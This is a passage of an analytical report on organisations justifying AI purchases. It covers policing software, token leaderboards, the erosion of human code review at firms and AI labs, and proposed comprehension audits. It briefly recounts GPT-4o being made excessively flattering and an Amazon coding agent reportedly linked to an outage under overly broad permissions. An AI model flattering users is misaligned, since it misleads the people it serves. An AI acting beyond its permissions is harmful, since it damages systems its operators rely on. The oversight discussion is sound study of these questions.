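| 40% | 5% | 60% | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
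| 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 2% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

The first system has 20 times the error rate of the last, but its reported accuracy is the same. It also appears better than the third, whose customers complain more often. A buyer who sees only the 98% figure cannot tell an excellent system from one whose users have stopped complaining.

Officers have little reason to report the system's errors, since a report takes time and brings them nothing in return. A manager who recommended the system and needs to renew the contract has a reason not to encourage such reports. Errors can therefore go unrecorded, as they do when patients don't appeal an insurer's mistaken denial.

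Counting every alert without evidence as false would also be wrong, because officers who arrive several minutes after a shot may find nothing if the gunman has left and nobody was hit. A vendor can fairly say that an alert without evidence might be correct, but the alert remains unconfirmed.

Suppose officers find evidence of gunfire after 1,500 of the 10,000 alerts and the police report 200 as errors, leaving 8,300 unresolved. Accuracy is 98% if the vendor counts all the unresolved alerts as correct, and 15% if a critic counts them all as wrong. To narrow the range, the city could check a random sample of 200 unresolved alerts by asking neighbours what they heard and looking at any camera footage. If it found signs of gunfire in 80 of them, it could estimate that about 3,320 of the unresolved alerts were real and that accuracy was around 48%. Some real shots would still leave no trace, so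 the true figure might be higher.

Alerts can also lead to arrests that seem to confirm them. Officers who rush to a reported shooting may search people nearby and find a gun on someone who hasn't fired it. If the force credits that arrest to the system, even a false alert counts as a success. To find out what the alert contributed, the force would need to know how many guns officers find when they search people in similar places without an alert.

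### Patrols that reduced crime

External research gives police good reasons to concentrate on particular places. In a Philadelphia experiment described by Mohler and colleagues, researchers ranked places by crime over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent years. They paired places with similar ranks and randomly chose one of each pair for extra foot patrols. The 60 places with extra patrols had 23% fewer crimes than the others.

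The ranking needed only a short calculation, but the patrols required officers to walk these areas for 16 hours a day, five days a week. The experiment does not show that a more sophisticated prediction would have reduced crime further, or that an officer driving through for 30 seconds would have had any effect.

Some evidence also supports working with people at high risk of violence. Saunders and colleagues cite a review that found promising results from "focused deterrence", in which police and community groups approach small groups of active offenders. Police and residents chose these people without a predictive model and had a plan for what to do after contacting them. Chicago's commanders had the names, but most districts had no such plan.

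People other than the police can also act on predictions. In Newark, New Jersey, analysts matched crime reports with land-use data and found that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide where to build affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. The Markup's account does not include a measure of how much crime this prevented. The city can measure it without relying on arrest counts by comparing assaults reported by residents near the improved lots with those reported near similar unchanged lots.

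## Targets for AI use in software companies and AI labs

Los Angeles police tracked the hours officers spent in areas that software had picked, a number that could rise whether or not crime fell. Many employers now keep similar counts, called adoption metrics, of how much their staff use AI. Examples include the number of active users, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of tokens staff consume (tokens are the short chunks of text by which AI companies measure and bill use). These figures are available in the first week, long before anyone knows whether the system has paid for itself, so they are useful to a manager who has to defend a large AI bill.

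Staff can meet a target for AI use without doing anything useful. In 2026 Meta and Amazon both had internal leaderboards that ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and both withdrew them. In May the Financial Times reported that some Amazon employees were giving an AI agent needless tasks to raise their totals, though nobody has published figures on how common this was. Suppose two engineers fix the same fault, one with 50,000 tokens and the other with 5 million because their agent kept repeating the same steps. The second engineer ranks far higher on the leaderboard and has cost the company 100 times as much.

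A target for output is harder to meet with busywork, but it can change what people accept from the AI. For illustration, suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check code, and one change in ten has a flaw. Suppose also that the chance of spotting a flaw after *t* minutes of reading is 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/20</sup>, so more time helps, but each extra minute helps less.

| | 20 changes a week | 40 changes a week |
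|---|---|---|
| Minutes per change | 30 | 15 |
| Flawed changes | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of catching each flaw | 78% | 53% |
| Flaws that get through | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Output doubles and the number of missed flaws more than quadruples, although the AI's code is no worse than before. The reviewer could keep spending 30 minutes on each change and let the rest wait, but then the team would miss its target. Under the threshold rule, every accepted change earns the credit *J*, so people have a reason to accept changes they are less sure about.

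### A mandate to double merged changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed mid-sized software firm that set such a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main code. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

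The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each person's output before and after starting, relative to colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. This accounts for early users already being much more productive than everyone else, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of other habits that developers changed in the month they took it up.

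The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers produced an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. In their main estimate, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and by 46% at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

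The target applied to everyone from the same day, so the study cannot separate the target's effect from that of anything else that changed across the company at the time.

Code review changed a great deal:

| Share of changes | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
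| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes the company merged or rejected in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for each of those 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. People were reviewing more code than before, and the number of changes that drew a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the total grew much faster.

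Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from a person's first review to merging, so this throughput did not come from faster careful review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which reduced overall delays because fewer changes had to wait for human review.

The available signs of quality did not get worse. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts, but 1.8 times as many changes overall. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse, because developers can only revert a fault once somebody notices it, and that may take longer when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues had no data on outages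 or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

### Whether the developers gamed the target

By Goodhart's law, a count of merged changes should become less informative once it is a target. He and colleagues ran four checks for this:

- If developers were only responding to pressure, output should have jumped soon after the announcement. Most of the rise came later, as each developer used AI more.
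- If they were splitting work into smaller pieces, changes should have shrunk. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.
- If they were padding the count with routine jobs, maintenance should have grown fastest. At April 2026 levels of use, maintenance grew 1.9 times, new features 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times.
- If they were simply working longer, they should have been active on many more days. Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

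These results rule out the crudest kinds of gaming but are weaker evidence against gaming that AI makes easy. A developer could ask an agent for a 60-line feature that no customer wants, and the change would pass the checks on size, type and working time. AI tools also tend to write longer code and tidier titles, and the researchers classified the work by title. They acknowledge that none of the checks measures the value of the added code.

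Spending rose along with output. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, went from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per change rose more than tenfold, to about $20, which is still little compared with the cost of an engineer's time. The purchase may well have been a good one, but the company couldn't tell from the metric it chose.

### Amazon's outages

Outages might reveal faults that reverts miss, but people can disagree about what caused them. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. The newspaper also reported that an Amazon cloud service had failed for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon blamed user error, specifically overly broad access permissions. After outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the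 newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon again denied that AI was at fault, and said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI.

The two accounts of the December failure are partly compatible, because a person can set permissions badly and an agent can then do more damage with them than a cautious engineer would. To find out whether AI raised the risk, Amazon would need to compare incident rates for AI-assisted changes and similar changes made without AI.

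Little evidence connects the outages with the 80% target. A developer can meet the target by asking an AI tool one question a week, and nobody has shown that the engineers involved in the outages were trying to meet it. Like embarrassment in the threshold rule, the reported sign-off rule would make Amazon accept fewer doubtful changes. It would also take more of senior engineers' time.

### More code than finished software

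After a change is merged, somebody still has to turn the code into a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows developers' output after they adopted each of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

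| What is counted | Output relative to no AI (1 = same) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager could truthfully report a seventeenfold increase or a 30% increase for the same developers. Someone who needs the tools to look good has an obvious reason to report the seventeenfold increase.

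Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Code from one stage has to be combined with human effort at the next, and they estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is:

*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Here *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Without more human effort, no amount of code can raise output by more than 26%. An employer that sets a target for code alone would soon gain almost nothing from meeting it.

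The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were coming out overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, so the 30% figure may not apply to the firm with the doubling mandate. Releases can also contain more than they used to.

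### Feeling faster

Instead of counting code, an employer could ask developers whether AI makes them faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how reliable such answers are. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which the programmers could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

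The programmers had no AI purchase to justify, so people can overestimate AI's benefit even without that pressure. A manager who does have a purchase to justify can therefore collect favourable answers without pressuring anyone.

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and is out of date. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, and METR considered the data unreliable because keen AI users were avoiding the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, and by more than the raw results suggested.

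METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026 and asked separately about speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. People may use AI for unimportant jobs that it does quickly, such as building an interactive chart nobody needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they were better judges or because they had become too sceptical.

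### Cutting jobs before the savings arrive

An employer that acts on an early estimate can end up short of staff. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and said it had been wrong to conclude that it did not need the roles.

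The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week doesn't seem to justify cutting 45 jobs. If one employee answers 40 calls a day, that is the work of ten people. Staff may handle fewer calls than that, and the bank may have had other reasons for the cuts. But like the governments that budgeted for savings in advance, it counted on a benefit it hadn't yet established. It could correct the mistake within weeks because the affected employees had a union to challenge the figures.

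### What AI labs report about themselves

When an AI lab announces that its own model writes most of its code, it is also promoting the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

The share of code written by AI can rise without any more work getting done. If people write 100 lines and AI writes 900, the AI share is 90%. If the AI then uses twice as many lines to do the same job, its share rises to about 95%. The share also doesn't show who decided what to build or whether anyone read the code.

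Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work. OpenAI publishes figures on experiment speed, its researchers' use of coding agents and how often people have to intervene. Neither company measures whether its staff understand what the AI has produced, and neither has said what value of these metrics would make it slow down.

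Different measures of AI's benefit to Anthropic give very different results:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day, spring 2026 compared with 2021–24 | 8 |
| Staff's median estimate of the boost to their output, March 2026 | 4 |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, autumn 2026 | about 2 |

The measures cover different things at different times, so they do not contradict one another. As in the GitHub data, the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to the final product. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic also thought the staff estimate was a little high.

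The eightfold figure may still reflect a large benefit. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that researchers' output had more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. METR has also criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, saying that one in an earlier risk report gave little evidence about overall risk.

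The last figure in the table comes from METR, an outside organisation that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR had no product to sell, but readers have to trust its judgement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

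### Audits of what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues worry that labs will approve AI's work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review has already become the constraint on how fast work proceeds at Anthropic.

The labs' internal review records are private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for those with signs of it. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Among changes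 with no sign of AI use, the share that someone reviewed stayed near 80%.

Other open-source data suggest the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agent-written changes that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share was close to 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. This suggests that teams can restore human review after an initial rush, although such comparisons can depend on whether the developer who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer.

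Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check understanding directly. Independent auditors with access to a lab's code would pick a piece of work, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible at short notice, as in an oral exam. Staff could use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers, and at least one of them would have to be able to explain each important part. They wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field fully can. If they failed, the lab would have to pause any release that depended on the work until it had fixed the problem.

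Auditors could learn a lot from a small sample. If a share *f* of a lab's projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 17 audits, that chance is 99% if a quarter of projects would fail, but only 58% if one in twenty would.

These audits would counter one effect of adoption metrics, because a team could no longer gain by approving work that nobody had read. But no lab has tried them. Staff can also understand a change perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is safe. And because a failed audit would delay a release, labs would have a reason to want lenient auditors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that labs should not choose their own auditors.

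### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later wrote that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

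Like the company with the doubling mandate, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable number than to a person's judgement. But the case only partly fits this section, because OpenAI wasn't trying to meet a target for its own use of AI, and there is no sign in its account that anyone needed the update to justify a cost. Trusting a trial with real users over a few testers' vague unease is often sensible. But people enjoy flattery, so users' approval was a poor measure of whether the model was good for them, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch.

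### The case for automated review

The labs have a serious argument for letting AI check AI's work. An automated reviewer can read every line of every change, at any hour, without getting bored. The human review it replaces was often cursory. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without writing a comment, even before AI took over most of the coding. If a tired engineer catches half of all faults and an AI reviewer catches 70%, moving review to AI makes the product safer.

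The comparison changes if the company can have both a person and an AI review each change. Suppose 100 changes have faults, and the person and the AI miss faults independently of each other. The person alone misses 50, the AI alone misses 30, and the two together miss 15. Dropping the person then doubles the number of faults that get through, even though the AI is the better reviewer. The increase could be larger if the AI reviewer tends to overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code, since a person may catch the ones both models miss.

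He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, and their data cannot show whether automated or human review finds more faults. A company could test this by planting known faults in a random sample of changes, sending each change to both kinds of reviewer, and removing the faults before release. The comparison would be fairest while the company still has engineers who regularly read the code.

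## Whether the need to justify is the cause

The software firm that doubled its merged changes had a target to meet, better tools, and more code than its reviewers could read. Any of the three could explain why a smaller share of changes got human review. Most of the other cases are just as hard to interpret, because someone needed the system to look worthwhile but someone also wanted to save money, look tough or clear a backlog.

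### What each explanation predicts

These motives often lead to the same decisions, but they would differ in when a deployer becomes harsher and in what happens to a system that loses money.

| Possible cause | Deployers should become harsher when | A system that loses money should |
|---|---|---|
| Need to justify the system | A renewal is near and results are below the promise | Stay, with a new measure of success |
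| Wish to cut spending | Budgets are tight, including in cases handled without AI | Go |
| Political demand for toughness | A scandal or an election puts pressure on ministers | Stay while toughness is popular |
| Workload | Reviewers have more cases than they can read | Stay only if it saves staff time |
| Automation bias | Reviewers see the output presented as authoritative | No prediction |

The desire for money can cause wrongful decisions without any AI. The BBC's *Contract cut with criticised 'litter police' in Maidstone* describes a company whose litter wardens bragged about their bonuses. A woman in Maidstone, England, was wrongly fined for feeding ducks.

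Workload can explain hasty reviews, but it doesn't explain a low threshold well. Every flag takes time to review, so an overworked team should want fewer of them. British police asked for the lower facial recognition threshold even though it gave them more faces to check.

Automation bias should produce mistakes in both directions, because a reviewer who trusts the system too much will accept its wrong approvals as readily as its wrong refusals. If most of the mistakes are ones that management counts as successes, some other motive is probably influencing reviewers.

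The wish to save money is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, but clients' returns could help test it. EviCore promised insurers $3 in savings for every $1 they paid. If the company mainly needed to keep that promise, returns would cluster just above $3, because it could stop seeking more savings once it reached that level. A company that simply wanted larger savings would have no reason to stop there.

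### How directly the documents show the motive

The evidence of motive is much more direct in some cases than in others:

| Evidence of motive | Cases | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders or an official inquiry linked decisions to promised savings | EviCore, Dutch childcare benefits, Robodebt | Profit at EviCore, political demand for toughness in the other two |
| Documents show a demand for savings or leads, but not a need to defend the system's cost | CVS, British facial recognition | Profit at CVS, the real value of leads to the police |
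| Only the incentives or the timing suggest it | WISeR, Michigan's fraud system, Chicago's list | Haste, a data fault, a lack of instructions to officers |

Even the cases in the top row do not clearly separate the motives. Robodebt existed to save money, so keeping the promise and cutting spending required almost the same decisions. In the Dutch case, staff left parents' objections waiting in the last months of the year so that the department could meet its annual target. This detail favours the promise as the motive, because a general wish to save money would not have become stronger as December approached.

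Former EviCore employees described the motive most explicitly, but they were anonymous, and it is not known whether the clients they had in mind paid a flat fee. There is therefore good evidence from a few cases that the need to justify an AI system changes how deployers use its outputs, but not enough to say how common this is.

Experiments add little support. Gino's *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (2008) reported that people used advice more when it cost them money, regardless of its quality. That would be almost exactly the effect in question, but the result is not safe to rely on. Gino was invited to explain the paper's data and any plans for replication on Many Co-Authors' page *Living #136*, which contains no statement from her.

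In contrast, *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) found that participants were less likely to use advisers who were relatively highly paid. The 1,503 participants could submit either their own score on a task or that of a higher-scoring adviser, and they kept their own about 25% of the time. However, they had not bought the advice, so they had no purchase to justify.

People may also overvalue AI before they have bought any. In experiments by Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), participants offered the most money for stock forecasts from an algorithm, although these were no better than forecasts from experts or peers. They continued to overpay even after detailed feedback on what the advice had earned them. A manager could therefore overvalue AI without having a purchase to justify.

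### Auditors who kept a share of the money

The case of Medicare's hospital auditors suggests that paying people for savings doesn't always lead to harmful decisions. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) studied four private firms that began auditing hospital stays for medical necessity in 2011, each in its own region of the United States. An algorithm flagged claims, and a nurse or medical coder usually read the file. The firm kept 9% to 12.5% of any money it reclaimed, after appeals.

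Shi measured the savings by comparing hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its stays audited in 2011, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Raising a hospital's audit rate by one percentage point reduced its admissions by about 2%, mostly in short stays. Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. In the lower estimate, 89% of the savings came from admissions hospitals stopped making, and the rest from money the auditors reclaimed.

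Shi then used a 2013 rule to look for harm to patients. The rule stopped auditors from questioning the need for a stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. A patient who reached the emergency department at 1am was less likely to stay past two midnights than one who arrived at 11pm, so auditors were more likely to review the stay. The two patients should otherwise be similar.

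In Florida, the rule reduced admissions by 0.7 percentage points among patients who arrived after midnight. For patients of moderate severity, it reduced admissions by 5 points, or a quarter of their admissions. Neither group became more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

This is good evidence that paying for savings can remove waste without obvious harm, but it applies to a fairly mild kind of refusal. Hospitals placed more patients under observation rather than sending more straight home, so these patients still received hospital care. But if a WISeR company refuses a Medicare patient's injection, the patient may get no treatment at all. Return visits also don't capture some kinds of harm, such as pain, though a rougher check by Shi found no increase in deaths.

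Other features of the audits probably limited the damage. They took place after treatment, and a firm earned nothing from a decision that a hospital overturned. In 2011, reviewers found no payment error in 57% of the files they read, so they were not simply confirming the algorithm's flags. But "unnecessary" can be a matter of opinion. According to RTI International's *Medicare Billing Audits*, the rules on medical necessity are vague in places, and the contractors' clinicians fill in the gaps case by case.

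The four firms also had similar contracts but audited at very different rates. Shi suggests that their backgrounds may be one reason, since one was mainly a debt collector and another a healthcare data company. Their percentage fees differed too, but a deployer's habits may still affect how it uses a system as much as its incentives do.

### Amsterdam stops Smart Check

Public bodies also abandon systems that disappoint them. Carnegie UK (2022) summarises a study that found 61 cases in which governments cancelled or paused automated decision systems. The researchers wrote in The MJ, a magazine for local government, that the reasons overlapped and that some organisations found their systems less useful than expected.

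Amsterdam built Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers had been making that decision, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, and the city hoped it would find more errors with fewer investigations. Officials forecast savings of €2.4m a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

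The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In a 2023 pilot, they ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to flag. It also had a new bias, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

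The excess flagging may have been easy to fix. Over half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real applicants. Raising it would have led to fewer investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

Members of the project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. He later told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot with such bias. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

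This is strong evidence that spending and a savings forecast do not always keep a system going. The city had decided beforehand what the model had to achieve, and the person who decided to stop had not helped build it. The builders' wish to carry on fits the research on escalation, though they may also have been right that the model could improve.

Favourable claims about Smart Check remained in public sources after it was cancelled. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use since September 2023 but still states that it can choose cases better than staff. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the pilot's results as positive and attributes the cancellation to the council's concerns.

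### Police systems that cities dropped

Several American police departments gave up predictive software because they got little from it. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists five. Milpitas, California, left a three-year, $37,000 contract with Geolitica after one year because "the minimal benefit did not justify continuing costs". Hagerstown, Maryland, commissioned a study that found crimes reported at a police station had distorted its software's predictions.

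These departments had spent little and probably had few public promises to defend. In Mountain View, California, the mayor had never heard of the software, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View, Palo Alto police dabbled with crime prediction software*. The software's low profile made it easy to cancel, but may also be why the police could keep paying for it for about five years while getting "mixed" results.

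Kent Police in England dropped PredPol partly because, as a superintendent said in BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, it had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but it was harder to show that the force had reduced crime as a result. Workload also contributed, because officers had less time to use the software.

Durham, North Carolina, looked more closely at results when it tried ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire. Researchers at Duke University evaluated the 12-month pilot. The counts in the table are approximate because they are based on the researchers' rounded percentages, as given in the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024).

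| How police learned of the gunfire | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter only | 825 | 73 | 9% |
| Emergency call only | 405 | 113 | 28% |
| Both | 217 | 96 | 44% |

ShotSpotter alerts with no matching phone report led to seven more incidents with an arrest, a 32% increase, and almost doubled the number in which police collected evidence. Police made about 118 extra trips for each additional incident with an arrest. The researchers could not tell whether ShotSpotter affected gun violence. In March 2024 the city council voted not to extend the contract, arguing that the data did not justify the cost or the possible harm to communities.

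In Chicago, the inspector general found that police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of their responses to alerts. The comparable share in Durham was about 16%, counting alerts with and without an accompanying emergency call. The vendor replied that an alert is itself evidence, because it includes a recording, and that shooters can pick up their shell casings.

Detroit's police chief has defended the same technology by saying it led to 256 arrests in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). Some of those arrests might have followed from emergency calls anyway, and Durham's evaluators had tried to exclude such cases.

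Money prompted some of the other cancellations. EFF reported that Little Rock, Arkansas, had paid for ShotSpotter with a federal grant and voted 5–3 to drop it when renewal would have cost the city $188,000. According to StateScoop, Baton Rouge, Louisiana, dropped it while cutting almost $9m from its police budget, though the police chief also said its success rate had fallen. Denver's $4.7m contract ends on 31 December, and Axios' *Denver police explore ShotSpotter alternatives* (2026) reports that the police plan to invite bids from other vendors.

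Tight budgets may therefore have opposite effects on different systems. They give a city a reason to cancel a gunshot detector, which costs money, but give an agency a reason to keep a system for refusing claims, which produces a savings figure, even if some of those savings came from refusing honest people's claims.

### When fear of blame prevents use

An organisation can also reject a system that would have helped. In the threshold rule, fear of embarrassment made the organisation act on fewer cases, and at the extreme, the same fear leads it to use no system at all.

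Oakland's police considered predictive software but decided against it. An official named Birch withdrew a funding request because the public could easily see the software as racial profiling. He told Motherboard, in *Minority Retort*, that it might reduce crime but that its unintended consequences would be more damaging. It is not clear that Oakland lost anything by this decision, because Birch also feared that the software would lead to more disproportionate stops of Black and Hispanic people, which would have harmed them as well as embarrassed the police.

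Experiments show that people can be too quick to give up on an algorithm. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, some of which were wrong. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model more readily than in a human who made similar mistakes.

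Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which suggests that people do not distrust algorithms in general. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A deployer's own specialists may therefore be the most likely to underuse a good system.

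Suppose caseworkers' investigations are needless 60% of the time and a model's 50% of the time. A newspaper reports on one of the model's mistakes, and the agency withdraws the model. For every 100 investigations, ten more people are now investigated needlessly, but reporters can't blame an algorithm for it. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

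### Counting other people's losses

The police cancellations are a good argument for asking what a system returns, since Milpitas might otherwise have paid for all three years. What a system returns, though, depends on whose losses are counted.

Shi's audits saved Medicare at least $24 for each dollar it spent on them. But hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Including their costs reduces the return to between about $3.80 and $4.70 per dollar spent. That is still a good return, and much of the hospitals' spending seems to have been a one-off.

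In the invented benefits agency, the same correction turns a gain into a loss. The agency recorded a gain of £18,000 in the month when its reviewers wrongly refused 90 honest claimants, but those claimants lost £54,000. Subtracting that leaves a loss of £36,000, the same as when the reviewers made no mistakes. Wrongful refusals only moved money from claimants to the agency, so on this measure a manager gains nothing by encouraging them.

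The difficulty is finding the 90 people, since many wrongly refused claimants never appeal.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could test this directly with EviCore's records. They would need each client's monthly dial setting, contract type, savings so far and renewal date, as well as reviewers' caseloads to allow for workload. Because clients renew at different times, researchers could separate the effect of an approaching renewal from that of a scandal or a new policy that affected every client at once.

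These invented figures show a pattern that would point to justification pressure. EviCore reviews every request that scores below the cut-off, so a higher cut-off is stricter.

| Clients | Usual cut-off | Cut-off just before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, savings below the promise | 75% | 85% |
| Flat fee, savings above the promise | 75% | 75% |
| EviCore bears the risk | 85% | 85% |

Profit would explain the permanently high cut-off in the bottom row, but it would not easily explain why EviCore became stricter only with flat-fee clients whose savings had fallen short. Automation bias would not explain any change in the cut-off, because it affects how reviewers respond to a case once they receive it.

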